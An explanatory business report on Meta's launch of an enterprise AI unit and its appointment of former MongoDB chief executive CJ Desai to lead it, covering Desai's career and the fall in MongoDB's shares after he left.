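# CJ Desai's appointment as Meta's Chief Enterprise Platform Officer

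## What Meta announced and what the job is

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced on Monday 28 September 2026 that it was starting Meta Enterprise Platform, a business to sell its artificial intelligence to other companies and to software developers. Meta hired Chirantan "CJ" Desai to run it. Desai had been chief executive of MongoDB, a database software company, for about 11 months. His title at Meta is Chief Enterprise Platform Officer, a new post, and he reports to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive.

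Meta makes almost all of its money from advertising. It has only a small business in enterprise software, which suppliers sell to organisations, usually under contract, along with support, security and administration. The appointment therefore raises questions about the company's direction.

### The announcement

Meta (2026) published the news on its website in a post titled "Launching Meta Enterprise Platform" at 8:36 a.m. New York time, a little under an hour before the stock market opened. According to the summary, the aim is to help businesses "use AI to grow". Zuckerberg wrote about it the same day on X and on Threads, Meta's social network. Dina (2026), in *"Next major pillar": Zuckerberg launches Meta Enterprise Platform*, quotes him calling it "the next major pillar of our business". That wording suggests that he wants the new business to rank alongside advertising.

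According to Dina, Zuckerberg wrote that the unit would begin by offering Meta's full technology stack, and he named four products. Muse, which Meta had launched for consumers earlier that month, is an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using other software. Meta Business Agent answers a company's customers on WhatsApp. The Muse API lets developers call Meta's models from their own software and pay by use. Muse Code is an agent that writes programs.

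*Meta launches enterprise AI platform to drive business opportunities* (Hutchinson, 2026) includes a longer extract from Zuckerberg's post. In it, he describes superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a source of new opportunities for people and businesses. He also lists what he thinks few other companies have: advanced models, leading agents, large-scale infrastructure and years of work with businesses. OpenAI, Google and some others also have the first three. The last is more particular to Meta, though most of that work has been selling advertisements.

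Desai made the same case on LinkedIn, writing that Meta has "a rare advantage in this transition" and pointing to the millions of advertisers and hundreds of millions of businesses that it already serves. *Meta hires MongoDB CEO CJ Desai to lead new enterprise AI business* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes his statement for the launch, in which he said the unit would turn Meta's AI into "products and services that companies can deploy for their own businesses", with security and privacy built in from the start. Hutchinson also credits Zuckerberg with a passage about AI redefining how organisations work, which appears to come from Desai's statement.

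### Selling advertisements and selling software

A business that wants to advertise on Facebook or Instagram can open an account, set a budget and start the same day. Meta's software runs an auction for each available ad slot in a user's feed and charges the winner. An advertiser who dislikes the results can stop the next day. The largest advertisers have account managers at Meta, but they buy ads through largely the same system.

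Advertising revenue is therefore roughly the number of advertisements shown multiplied by their average price. PPC Land's *Meta reports 26% revenue growth amid infrastructure spending surge* (2025) gives the figures for the third quarter of 2025. The number of advertisements shown rose 14% and the average price rose 10%, which together account for roughly the 26% growth in advertising revenue that Meta reported. Advertising brought in $50.08 billion of that quarter's $51.24 billion in revenue, just under 98%. Headsets and glasses made $470 million. The remaining $690 million came mainly from the fees businesses pay to message customers on WhatsApp and from the paid subscription Meta Verified. In its results for the second quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) still listed "our reliance on advertising revenue" among the risks to its business.

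Enterprise software sells more slowly, largely because the product needs access to information that the customer guards. A programming agent reads the company's source code, and a customer-service agent may read order histories and complaints. Before a large buyer signs, its security staff question the supplier and review outside audits, and its lawyers negotiate where the data will be stored, whether the supplier may train models on it, and what the supplier owes if the service goes down. A trial in one department often follows. This process can take most of a year, and the supplier has to pay salespeople and engineers before any revenue arrives. After the sale, the customer expects someone to answer the phone when the system fails at night.

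In exchange, the supplier gets recurring revenue, income that repeats through subscriptions or steady usage, from a customer for whom leaving would be a lot of work. Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors in October 2026 that she hoped for this. Estrada (2026) reports in *Meta's CFO Susan Li has a new AI customer in mind* that Meta plans to charge through subscriptions, usage-based APIs and messaging, among other ways. Li expected the opportunity to develop "over multiple years".

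Some of these ways of charging require less of the slow sales process than others. A developer can register for an API with a credit card, pay for what the software uses and leave at will, which is more like buying ads than signing a software contract. A bank that wants an agent working inside its own systems will insist on a contract. Meta could therefore earn a fair amount from the Muse API without becoming good at traditional enterprise sales.

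Privacy is harder for Meta than for most suppliers because its main business uses people's data to choose which ads they see. Desai's remark about security and privacy addresses a doubt that buyers are likely to raise. Deutscher describes a feature called Muse Confidential VM, which Meta plans to release later in 2026. It isolates each copy of Muse so that even Meta cannot see the contents, and Meta plans a "continuous audit" so that users can check the technology. A buyer's security staff could test a feature like that, which would make it much more useful to them than a general assurance.

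Meta had revenue of $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026), so Meta Enterprise Platform would need to bring in about $650 million a quarter to supply even 1% of the total. A unit could do very well by the standards of a software start-up and still add little to Meta's revenue.

### The post and its place in the company

In the Reuters article *Meta taps MongoDB CEO Desai to drive enterprise AI push*, Varghese and Singh (2026) describe the job in almost the same words as Desai's statement. They call the role newly created and write that Desai will report directly to Zuckerberg and focus on turning Meta's AI stack into products that companies can deploy. The stack is the set of layers an AI service needs, from data centres and chips through the models to the agents people use. Taken literally, the mandate puts building products before selling them. That fits Desai's earlier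 work, which included running product and engineering at the internet company Cloudflare and a long period at the business-software company ServiceNow.

Several of the layers already have someone in charge. Meta's *Media Gallery*, the company's public list of its executives, has Desai alongside these holders of senior posts:

- Javier Olivan, chief operating officer
- Alexandr Wang, chief AI officer
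- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer
- Alex Schultz, chief data officer

The same list includes the heads of infrastructure, WhatsApp and the Global Business Group, the part of Meta that deals with large advertisers. According to Meta's *Leadership and governance*, Bosworth leads its work on virtual and augmented reality, AI and consumer hardware. Wang's title and Bosworth's remit therefore both include AI, which Desai now has to turn into products. To sell Meta Business Agent to an airline, for example, he would probably need cooperation from the people who run the models, from WhatsApp, and from whoever already handles the airline's advertising.

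Desai reports directly to Zuckerberg, so when Desai's needs conflict with another executive's, he can take the dispute to the person who settles it. Zuckerberg also controls the shareholder vote, so his backing counts for more than a chief executive's would at most companies.

Beyond this, the reporting line doesn't show how much money Desai has, whether the engineers who build Muse Code work for him, or whether he can set the price of the Muse API or claim computing capacity that the consumer products also want. It is also an unreliable measure of rank. When Meta made Schultz its first chief data officer, Axios' *Meta names Alex Schultz first-ever chief data officer* said he reported to Olivan while sitting on Zuckerberg's leadership team. An executive at Meta can evidently belong to the inner group without reporting directly to Zuckerberg. Desai's reporting line is a sign of Zuckerberg's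 personal interest, which is some evidence of authority, but budgets and headcount would be much better evidence.

Early sources give few details about when Desai started or who works under him. Meta's post said he "will join", and neither Dina nor Varghese and Singh give his first day or name a team that moved under him. Estrada, writing on 22 October, calls him the former chief executive of MongoDB and says Meta hired him to build out the platform, but doesn't name a deputy or anyone he had recruited. The executive list is undated and gives only his name and title.

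Meta's last annual pay disclosure could not have included Desai's pay, because it came out more than five months before he was hired. Creately's *Meta Platforms, Inc* dates it to 16 April 2026. The next one is due in spring 2027. US rules require the disclosure to cover the chief executive, the finance chief and the three other best-paid executive officers, so Desai's pay will appear only if Meta counts him as an executive officer and he ranks among those three. A large share grant on joining would make that more likely.

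### What was missing on the day

Deutscher noted at the time that Meta had shared few details. The reports by Dina and by Varghese and Singh contain no prices for business customers, release dates for business versions of the products, customer names or sales targets. They also leave unclear whether Desai would build a new sales force or use the one that sells advertisements. Companies often withhold such details at a launch, so little can be inferred from their absence. Without them, though, nobody could check the word "pillar" against any figures on 28 September.

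Meta also left unclear whether it will sell computing power itself, which affects what sort of business this is. In July 2026 Zuckerberg told investors that he saw large potential in selling businesses AI tools, APIs and computing capacity, as Kanchwala reports in *Meta Earnings*. The four products announced in September include the tools and the API but not raw computing capacity, although the phrase "full technology stack" could be stretched to include it.

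The other is who the customers are. "Enterprise" normally means large organisations with purchasing departments and security staff. But on 1 October, three days after the launch, MediaPost's *Meta Launches More Business-Facing Muse AI Offerings* (2026) described Meta as bringing its full technology stack to small and medium-sized businesses. Li also spoke of small businesses and enterprises together in October. Selling to a bakery that takes orders over WhatsApp requires different people and different contracts from selling to an insurer with 40,000 staff.

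### Four possible readings

Meta may be building a full enterprise software company, selling access to its models, extending its messaging business to larger customers, or showing investors a return on its AI spending. More than one of these may be true, and each would produce different evidence.

The natural reading of Desai's mandate is that Meta wants to build a full software company, and Estrada describes its eventual goal as competing across parts of the enterprise software and AI markets. Li told investors that "traditional enterprise companies" do not have the field "locked down". If Meta is serious about this, it will have to hire many salespeople and support engineers, pass security reviews and sign multi-year contracts. Those costs would come early and be hard to hide from competitors, who would lose staff to Meta.

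Selling access to models would require far less. Meta could do this through the Muse API and Muse Code, charging developers for what they use and competing on the quality and price of its models. Li came close to this view when she observed that some leading companies in the field did not exist a few years ago and had invested heavily in developing models, as Meta had. Signs of this approach would appear in usage, prices and the number of developers who stay. Desai's background would be useful for this work but hardly essential.

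Messaging is where Meta already has paying business customers outside advertising. WhatsApp fees made up a good part of its $690 million in other revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta Business Agent works where those businesses already talk to their own customers. If Meta extends this business, it would probably start with small firms and move on to larger ones, as the offerings of 1 October suggest. The first visible result would probably be growth in paid messaging.

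The most sceptical of the four readings is that Meta launched the business to reassure investors about its AI spending. Bell (2026) states this in the headline *Meta is starting an enterprise business to justify its massive AI spending*, and Hutchinson writes of another source of revenue for an increasingly costly AI business. Estrada reports that Meta expects capital expenditure, money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, of between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026. A wish to reassure shareholders would explain why the launch had a famous hire and no numbers. It would also fit Li's promise to scale investment only behind "demonstrated customer demand", although a careful finance chief would say the same about a venture she believed in. The motive is compatible with any of the other three plans, since a business that earns money would ultimately reassure shareholders.

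## Desai's career before Meta

Desai has spent nearly all of his career in enterprise technology, mostly as a product executive. His only job as chief executive was at MongoDB and lasted less than a year.

| Company | Dates | What it sold | Desai's last post there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Dates not published | Databases and business software | Not published |
| Symantec | November 2004 to September 2013 | Security and backup software | Executive vice president, Information Management |
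| EMC | September 2013 to December 2016 | Data storage | President, Emerging Technologies Division |
| ServiceNow | December 2016 to July 2024 | Software that routes and automates work | President and chief operating officer |
| Cloudflare | October 2024 to November 2025 | Internet security and network services | President of product and engineering |
| MongoDB | November 2025 to September 2026 | Databases | President and chief executive |

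### Illinois, Oracle, Symantec and EMC

MSCI's biography, *Chirantan "CJ" Desai*, gives the most exact dates for Desai's early jobs. He joined the index company's board in March 2024. He has a master's degree in computer science and an MBA, both from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. In *CJ Desai*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, Desai (2024) recalled being a graduate student there when the university introduced Mosaic, an early web browser that showed pictures next to text. He wrote that Mosaic brought the web from academics to the general public, and that he has looked for work on that kind of technology ever since.

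Desai's first employer was Oracle. When they announced his appointments, Cloudflare (2024) and MongoDB (2025) both described him as a key member of the team that launched Oracle's first cloud service. MSCI's biography uses almost the same words. All three companies probably took the description from Desai's own CV, so their agreement is little extra evidence that it is accurate. None of them names the service or gives his title at Oracle.

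In November 2004 he moved to Symantec, best known for Norton antivirus software, and stayed almost nine years. According to Cloudflare, he ran products that protected email and web traffic, servers, mobile phones and endpoints (the laptops and other devices staff work on). MSCI lists him as general manager of the Endpoint and Mobility Group from May 2011 to May 2012. In January 2013 he became executive vice president of Information Management, which sold backup and other software for managing company data.

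EMC, a maker of data-storage equipment, hired him that September. A year later he became president of its Emerging Technologies Division, where he was responsible for the profit and loss of its products and focused on launching and growing new lines. Of his earlier jobs, this one looks most like the job at Meta, because he was building new businesses inside a large company that earned most of its money elsewhere. It is also one of the least documented. Neither MSCI nor Cloudflare names a product he launched there or gives the division's sales, so it is hard to tell how well he did.

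### ServiceNow

Desai joined ServiceNow in December 2016 as chief product officer. The company sells software that routes and automates work inside large organisations. When an employee's laptop breaks, for example, the employee fills in a form, and the software opens a record, routes it to the right support team, sends a manager an approval request for a replacement and sends reminders to anyone who hasn't responded. A new hire requires a longer series of tasks across personnel, payroll, IT and building security. Without such software, staff pass these requests along by email, and some requests get lost. Morningstar's *ServiceNow Inc* lists IT services and operations, employee requests, customer service and security among the work the company's applications coordinate.

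ServiceNow prices most of its products per user. In its quarterly report for June 2024, the company said that its contracts generally run for 12 to 36 months, that customers usually cannot cancel early, and that it typically bills them annually. Its direct sales organisation, including sales through systems integrators, brought in 79% of that quarter's revenue. The company often signs a large part of a quarter's deals in the last two weeks. Its renewal rate, measured by contract value, was 98%. Meta has done little of this slow, contract-based selling.

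Desai added engineering to his title in March 2021, became chief operating officer in January 2022 and also became president in January 2023. By the end, according to Cloudflare, he oversaw products, design, AI research, engineering, cloud operations, customer support and "customer success" (the staff who help buyers use what they have bought), a list that does not include sales.

ServiceNow's revenue grew about sevenfold while Desai was there. Cloudflare, MongoDB and Desai all say that annualised revenue (the current rate projected over a full year) rose from $1.5 billion to more than $10 billion. The second figure is consistent with ServiceNow (2024), which reported $2.63 billion for his last full quarter, or $10.5 billion over a year. Over seven and a half years, that is average growth of roughly 30% a year. Growth had slowed to 22% by the end, as one would expect at that size. The company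 then had 1,988 customers paying more than $1 million a year, 15% more than a year earlier.

MongoDB describes this growth as organic, meaning that it did not come from buying other companies' revenue. ServiceNow did make smaller acquisitions for their technology. On the day Desai left, the company announced that it had acquired Raytion, a German search software company.

ServiceNow's product range widened too. The company started with software for IT help desks. By mid-2024 it sorted its applications into four groups: technology, customers and particular industries, employees, and tools for customers to build their own applications. In a farewell LinkedIn post, quoted in CRN's *ServiceNow*, Desai counted 16 major platform releases, or about two a year.

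When he joined Cloudflare, Desai said that a company should learn which problems trouble its customers most, improve its main product, and then add related products that solve those problems. This works well for software like ServiceNow's. Once a company handles its IT requests there, its HR department can use the same forms, approvals and user accounts, so a second product is usually easier to sell than the first. Desai called his approach "one of the reasons" for the growth.

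Generative AI was the last big addition. ServiceNow reported that the value of new contracts for Now Assist, its generative AI product, doubled from the previous quarter in the spring of 2024, but did not publish the amount. Eleven of the deals were worth more than $1 million each, it said. ServiceNow also began letting customers connect outside AI models. CRN credits Desai with a big role in these products. This work is his clearest experience of getting large companies to pay for AI, although the business was still young when he left.

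Desai can claim a good part of ServiceNow's growth, but it is hard to say how much. He led its product work for seven and a half years, long enough for a product to go from an idea to a paid contract and then a renewal. But ServiceNow was already selling well when he arrived, and other people appear to have run the sales force. Companies were also moving their software to the cloud, which helped most firms in the business.

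ServiceNow's growth after Desai left is weak evidence of how much the company depended on him. A year later, it reported that subscription revenue was growing by 22.5%, compared with 23% in his last quarter. The company evidently didn't need him there from day to day to keep growing. But its contracts ran for up to three years and its renewal rate was 98%, so much of the revenue in mid-2025 must have come from customers who had signed while he was in charge of the products. A few more years of figures would be better evidence, though by then his successors would deserve more of the credit or blame.

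### How he left ServiceNow

ServiceNow announced on 24 July 2024 that Desai had resigned. It gave its fullest account in the legal notes to its quarterly report, which said it had received a complaint through its internal processes about potential compliance issues related to one of its government contracts. It opened an internal investigation with help from outside lawyers. The claims concerned its March 2023 hiring of the US Army's chief information officer as its head of global public sector.

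The board determined that Desai and the person hired had violated company policy "regarding a possible conflict relating to such individual's hiring". ServiceNow and Desai then agreed that he would resign from all his positions immediately. The person hired also left.

ServiceNow informed the Department of Justice, the Defense Department's inspector general and the Army office that handles suspending and barring suppliers from government contracts. The Justice Department began its own investigation, which was still open in April 2026. ServiceNow said it was cooperating and could not predict the investigation's timing, outcome or possible impact.

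According to a regulatory filing quoted by CRN, Desai cooperated fully with the investigation and maintains that he did not intentionally violate company policy. He did not respond to CRN's request for more information. In the LinkedIn post, he wrote that it was time for "a new challenge" and that he would soon start a new chapter in AI and data. ServiceNow said in its results announcement that it believed the incident was isolated.

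The quarterly report does not specify what the policy required or which of Desai's actions violated it, and it does not accuse him of breaking the law. His employer's board found only that he had violated the company's own policy.

Later employers could read all of this before hiring him. Cloudflare announced his appointment 11 weeks after he resigned, and MongoDB's board backed him unanimously about a year after that. Neither company's announcement mentioned the investigation.

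### Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a large network that sits between websites and the people who visit them. It speeds up pages by delivering them from computers near the visitor, and it blocks attacks before they reach the site. It also sells security for companies' internal networks, as well as tools for developers to build and run applications. Its customers range from small businesses and charities to governments and the largest brands.

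Cloudflare was trying to reach $5 billion in annual recurring revenue and wanted executives who had worked at that scale. In February 2024 it appointed Mark Anderson as president of revenue, in charge of sales. In March it appointed Stephanie Cohen, from Goldman Sachs, as its first chief strategy officer, a job that included getting Cloudflare into more boardrooms. Desai joined in October as president of product and engineering. He wrote that he would help expand and refine the products and make sure they suited a growing customer base, much as he had at ServiceNow.

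Desai stayed at Cloudflare for 13 months. PYMNTS's *MongoDB Names Cloudflare Executive CJ Desai as President and CEO* reports that Cloudflare announced on 30 October 2025 that he would step down on 7 November to run another public company, which Cloudflare did not name.

There is little evidence for judging Desai's work at Cloudflare. MongoDB credited him with driving product strategy and execution there "during a period of strong revenue growth and stock performance", but gave no figures and named no product. The word "during" means only that the two happened at the same time. Engineers would have had to design, build and test any product Desai started in late 2024, and customers would then have had to review and buy it, so most of what Cloudflare sold in 2025 was probably on sale or well under way when he arrived. His thirteen months there were still long enough to change priorities, reorganise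 teams and speed up work that others had started.

### MongoDB

Desai became MongoDB's president and chief executive on 10 November 2025. The board had hired a search firm to find someone with experience in cloud infrastructure, AI and enterprise software. He succeeded Dev Ittycheria, who had run the company for 11 years and stayed on as a director and adviser to Desai.

MongoDB sells database software, which applications use to store their data. Its two main products are Atlas, a cloud service that MongoDB runs and charges for largely by use, and Enterprise Advanced (EA), a licensed version that customers run on their own systems. MongoDB (2025) reported that Atlas supplied 74% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2025.

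MongoDB's growth was already picking up before Desai arrived. Fintool's *CJ Desai* puts the company's revenue for the year to January 2025 at $2.01 billion, up 19%. By the summer of 2025, revenue was growing by 24% and Atlas by 29%. On the day it named Desai, MongoDB told investors that the quarter just ended would beat its forecast, thanks to Atlas.

Three sets of quarterly results cover Desai's time at MongoDB. In March, MongoDB (2026) reported growth of 27% for the quarter to January, and he was in charge for all but nine days of that quarter. In May, MongoDB (2026) reported growth of 25%, and in September, MongoDB (2026) reported 30%, the fastest in several years.

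| Quarter | Chief executive | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Atlas growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Ittycheria | $591.4 million | 24% | 29% |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | Desai, from 10 November | $695.1 million | 27% | 29% |
| February to April 2026 | Desai | $687.6 million | 25% | Just over 29% |
| May to July 2026 | Desai | $771.8 million | 30% | About 29% |

Atlas grew at almost the same rate under Desai as it had just before him. Most of the acceleration came from the rest of the business, which MongoDB reports as "EA & other". The published shares and growth rates imply that EA & other contributed roughly 3 of the 24 percentage points of growth in the summer of 2025 and roughly 9 of the 30 a year later. EA & other grew by about 36% in Desai's last reported quarter.

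That 36% is hard to interpret because licence revenue is uneven. When a customer runs the software itself, the supplier generally records a large part of the price on delivery instead of spreading it over the contract. ServiceNow says it does this for its own self-hosted software. A few big contracts can lift a single quarter's revenue. According to VectorShift's summary of MongoDB's results, one large bundled deal in the quarter to January moved enough revenue from Atlas to EA to reduce Atlas's growth by about a percentage point.

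MongoDB didn't expect the jump to last. Quartr's *MongoDB (MDB) Q2 2027 earnings summary* gives the company's forecast as 11% full-year growth in EA and other revenue. After quarters of 13% and 36%, that implies little or no growth in the second half. Even so, it would be this part of the business's first year of double-digit growth in three years, so the growth may reflect some real improvement during Desai's time there as well as good timing.

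Desai also deserves some credit for keeping Atlas's growth at 29%, since a new chief executive could easily have slowed it. Growing at the same rate from a larger base takes more new revenue. Atlas's quarterly revenue rose by roughly $127 million from a year earlier in the quarter to July 2026, compared with about $98 million in the same quarter of 2025.

Desai's clearest changes were to the people in charge of customers and sales. The head of sales was leaving, and in March MongoDB (2026) announced Ryan Mac Ban as chief revenue officer, reporting to Desai. It had recently appointed Erica Volini as chief customer officer. Mac Ban started on 27 April 2026, three days before the end of a quarter, so only one set of results from Desai's time reflects Mac Ban's work to any extent. Those results were the strongest of Desai's time there, but a head of sales can't do much about large contracts in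 the first three months, since customers have usually been negotiating them for longer.

MongoDB also released more products for AI applications. Pulse 2.0's *MongoDB Reports Q2 Fiscal 2027 Revenue Of $771.8 Million, Up 30%* mentions automated embeddings and a service for embedding and reranking. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text, so a search for "cancel my order" can find a document about refunds. Reranking then reorders the results to put the most relevant first. AI agents need this kind of search to find the right information in a company's records. MongoDB was already advertising AI-powered data retrieval on the day it announced Desai's appointment, so he was extending an existing product line.

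MongoDB's growth was already accelerating when Desai took over, and it continued to accelerate. He probably contributed only modestly to this, because customers pay for Atlas as they use it, and much of that use comes from applications they built before he arrived. He left before his new sales team's results could be judged. Whiting (2026) reports in *MongoDB CEO Desai Leaves For New Position At Meta* that Ittycheria returned as interim chief executive on the day the news of Desai's move came out.

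### How the record fits the job

The part of Desai's experience that best fits the Meta job is building products for large companies. He has worked for more than 20 years on software that a customer's security staff would examine before the company bought it, and many of the products at Symantec and Cloudflare were security products. He should know what those staff will ask Meta about privacy and which answers will satisfy them.

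Desai has less sales experience than his titles suggest. He was responsible for profit and loss at EMC, and the head of sales reported to him at MongoDB. But Anderson ran revenue at Cloudflare, and at ServiceNow Desai seems to have managed customers mainly after they had signed. At Meta he will probably need to hire an experienced head of enterprise sales early, as he did at MongoDB.

Desai has worked with several kinds of customer. ServiceNow sells mainly to large organisations under long contracts, while Cloudflare and MongoDB also serve developers and smaller firms. MongoDB had more than 65,200 customers in January 2026. It charges for Atlas by use, much as Meta does for the Muse API. Desai has no comparable experience with the small shops and restaurants that talk to their customers on WhatsApp.

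Desai also has no known experience running a frontier AI laboratory, one that trains the most capable models. He oversaw AI research at ServiceNow, but its business was putting AI into workflow software. This matters less because Meta already has Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer. But if a customer complains that Muse Code is worse than a rival's programming agent, Desai may not be able to fix the underlying model himself.

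Desai is not known to have run an advertising business either. Meta's best contacts at most large companies are in marketing departments, while he has mostly sold to the people who run IT.

A bigger limitation is that companies were already buying ServiceNow's, Cloudflare's and MongoDB's products when he joined. ServiceNow had $1.5 billion in annualised revenue, and MongoDB had more than $2 billion a year. At Meta he has to persuade companies to buy enterprise software from a supplier they know for advertising. His years at EMC are the nearest thing to evidence on whether he can do that, but no figures are available for that period.

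Desai's career is a better guide to how he will work than to how well the business will do. He will probably try to establish one or two products with customers and then add others on the same platform, since he did that at ServiceNow and recommended it at Cloudflare. He will probably also recruit senior people from enterprise software. Whether customers buy depends on Meta's models, prices, reputation and competitors, none of which he controlled in his earlier jobs. Companies also rarely offer a post like this to someone whose last few employers did badly, so almost any candidate would have had impressive growth figures.

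It is also unclear how long he will stay. He spent almost nine years at Symantec and more than seven at ServiceNow, but only 13 months at Cloudflare and less than 11 at MongoDB. He left both Cloudflare and MongoDB for a job with more responsibility or at a much larger company, so the short stays may not mean he is restless. But Susan Li has told investors to expect the enterprise business to develop over several years, and if Desai stays at Meta only as long as he did at MongoDB, he will leave by about August 2027.

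## What the departure did to MongoDB

MongoDB announced Desai's resignation, effective immediately, on the morning of 28 September. By the end of the day, the company's shares had lost almost a fifth of their value. The business has held up fairly well since then, but in early December the company still had no permanent chief executive.

### The handover

According to StockStory's *Why MongoDB (MDB) Stock Is Nosediving* (2026), MongoDB disclosed the change in a press release and a regulatory filing. The board appointed Dev Ittycheria, who had run the company before Desai, as interim president and chief executive, and hired a search firm to find a permanent successor. It also reaffirmed the quarterly and full-year forecasts it had issued on 1 September. Investors tend to worry that a chief executive who leaves suddenly has seen bad results coming, and by reaffirming the forecasts the board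 signaled that it did not expect any.

Whiting quotes Tom Killalea, the chairman, as saying there was "no better person" for the interim job. Chairmen generally say this sort of thing, but Ittycheria was a strong choice. He had been out of the post for less than 11 months and had stayed on the board. According to The Stack's *MongoDB CEO Dev Ittycheria resigns after a rip-roaring 11-year run*, he took over in September 2014, when MongoDB had revenue of $35 million, and took the company public in 2017. Revenue had reached $2.3 billion by the time he handed over to Desai. (Whiting's article dates the start of his first term to 2024, a misprint for 2014.)

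The 2025 handover was much more orderly. MongoDB (2025) told the regulator that Ittycheria had given notice on 29 October and would leave on 9 November. The company named Desai his successor on 3 November, so the board had evidently started looking well before the formal notice.

In 2026 the board had no successor ready. EconoTimes' *MongoDB Stock Falls 12% Premarket Despite Earnings Beat and Higher Forecast* (2026) reports that the board was still searching on 2 December, nine weeks after Desai left. A search for a chief executive often takes several months, but Ittycheria had already chosen once to retire from full-time work, so he probably doesn't want to stay for years.

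Whiting's account of the announcement does not mention a notice period, forfeited shares, or a non-compete agreement. Executives who resign usually lose their unvested shares, and new employers often make up the loss, so Meta would bear any such cost. Meta does not sell databases, so a non-compete would have mattered little. A promise not to recruit former colleagues would matter more, since Desai will need experienced enterprise salespeople.

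### How far the shares fell

News reports put the fall at anything from 18% to 27%. These figures are compatible, because they describe different moments on the same day.

Whiting reports that at 9:50 a.m. in New York, 20 minutes after the market opened, MongoDB's shares had dropped about $85 to around $325. This implies that they had closed at about $410 the previous Friday and had since fallen 21%. BFM Bourse's *MongoDB plonge, Meta débauche son CEO* reports that they opened at $306, down 25%, which implies a similar previous close of $408.

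The table uses $410 as the starting price. Where a source gives only a percentage, the price follows from that.

| Time in New York, 28 September | Fall | Share price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the market opened | 22.3% | About $319 | StockStory |
| 9:30 a.m., the open | 25% | $306 | BFM Bourse |
| The day's low, before about 2 p.m. | 27% | About $299 | Dina, citing Business Insider |
| 9:50 a.m. | 21% | About $325 | Whiting |
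| By about 10:45 a.m. | 18% | About $336 | Varghese and Singh |
| Just after the 4 p.m. close | More than 18% | Just under $336 | Deutscher |

The low probably came in the first few minutes of trading, since the shares were already recovering by 9:50. They seem to have closed roughly where they were after the first hour or so. Trader-Zeitung's *MongoDB* (2026) gives the day's fall as 19%, so the best estimate for the close is a fall of 18% to 19%, to between $332 and $336. The 27% figure is accurate, but only for the day's low. The close is a better measure of what investors thought once they had read the news.

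Dina reports that Business Insider called the 28 September low the shares' lowest price in nearly two months. The shares had therefore traded at about $299 as recently as early August, so even at its worst the fall erased only the gains of the previous two months.

### The abnormal return and the value lost

Share prices move partly with the market and their sector, so economists who study the effect of an announcement calculate an abnormal return, the part of a share's move that those movements do not explain. They estimate how far the share usually moves when the sector moves by 1%, multiply that by the sector's percentage move on the day, and subtract the result from the share's return.

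Suppose software shares as a group fell 1% on 28 September and MongoDB usually moves 1.5 times as far as the group. Investors would have expected MongoDB to fall 1.5% without any news of its own. With an actual fall of 18.5%, the abnormal return would be −17%.

Only a large move in the software sector would change the estimate much. If MongoDB usually moved in step with other software companies, a 2% fall in the sector would make the abnormal return about −16.5%, and a 2% rise would make it about −20.5%. Software shares as a group do not often move more than 2% in a day, so a reasonable range is −16% to −21%.

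Subtracting the sector's move could also remove some of the effect of Meta's news on MongoDB. Dina notes that software shares had fallen earlier in the year on fears that AI tools would replace the companies' products. Meta's launch could have revived those fears and pushed the whole sector down. In that case, the subtraction would be right for measuring the loss of Desai alone, but it would understate the total damage that Meta's announcement did to MongoDB.

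At $410 a share, MongoDB was worth about $34 billion before the announcement. It was down about $9 billion at the day's low and around $6.2 billion at the close. The range of abnormal returns corresponds to a loss of between $5.4 billion and $7.1 billion. These figures are based on MongoDB's net profit of $61 million, or 74 cents a share, in the quarter to October, which implies about 82 million shares. That count includes some shares that employees have been promised but don't yet own.

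The $6.2 billion is about twice the revenue MongoDB expected for the whole year. Desai probably contributed only modestly to the company's growth in his 11 months there, so most of that sum must reflect something other than his past work.

At $410 a share, MongoDB was worth about 11 times its expected annual revenue, so most of its value rested on growth many years away. A small loss of confidence in the long-term plan is therefore enough to produce a fall like this one. A textbook formula, which is simpler than real valuations, values a company at next year's cash flow divided by the gap between the return investors require and the cash flow's growth rate. If investors require 10% and expect 7% growth forever, the gap is 3 percentage points. If they lower their growth forecast to 6.3%, the gap widens to 3.7 points and the value falls by 19%.

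Investors had reason to lose some confidence because they didn't know who would run the company or whether that person would keep Desai's plans. They may also have read his resignation as a sign that he doubted MongoDB's prospects, which he knew better than they did. But he could have been very optimistic about MongoDB and still left, because Mark Zuckerberg had offered him a senior job at a far larger company.

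### What analysts said

The brokerage Piper Sandler called the departure "disappointing" but said MongoDB was still well placed strategically and that the fall in its shares was "overdone", according to a note quoted in the Reuters article *Meta taps MongoDB CEO Desai to drive enterprise AI push*. The article reports an 18% fall, which suggests that Piper Sandler was judging something close to the final fall rather than the 27% low.

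StockStory, which publishes commentary on shares, was more worried. It pointed out that Desai had left on the eve of MongoDB's scheduled investor day, where a company's leaders present their long-term plans to shareholders. The timing was awkward because the chief executive normally makes the main presentation and answers for the targets in later years, and an interim chief executive cannot promise to stay that long. StockStory also argued that the turnover came at the start of MongoDB's expansion in AI and would hold down the price investors would pay for each dollar of its earnings or sales until a permanent leader had proved himself.

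For a few weeks, the share price gave some support to Piper Sandler's advice to buy. Insider Monkey's *Can MongoDB (MDB) Hold Its Guidance After Losing Its Chief Executive?* gives a closing price of $348.69 on 19 October, about 4% above the close on the day Desai left but still 15% below $410. By 4 December the price had fallen to about $260, according to InTickers' *MongoDB, Inc. (MDB) Stock Analysis*. Someone who followed Piper Sandler's advice and held the shares until then would have lost more than a fifth of their money. But the later fall came partly from new information about MongoDB's growth, so it doesn't show that the market's first reaction was the right size.

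### The results since he left

On 1 December, MongoDB (2026) published its results for the quarter that ended on 31 October. Desai had been in charge for the first eight of that quarter's 13 weeks.

MongoDB's revenue grew 24% to $781.7 million, according to EconoTimes, after growing 30% in the previous quarter. Atlas, its cloud service, grew 29%, the same rate as in the previous quarter. The slowdown came from EA & other, where growth dropped from 36% to 10%.

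The slowdown can't be attributed to Desai's departure. On 1 September, while he was still in charge, MongoDB issued a forecast that implied little or no growth in EA & other in the second half of the year, so 10% growth was better than it had expected. The steady growth in Atlas is also little evidence of the departure's effect, since customers had no reason to switch off existing applications because the chief executive had left.

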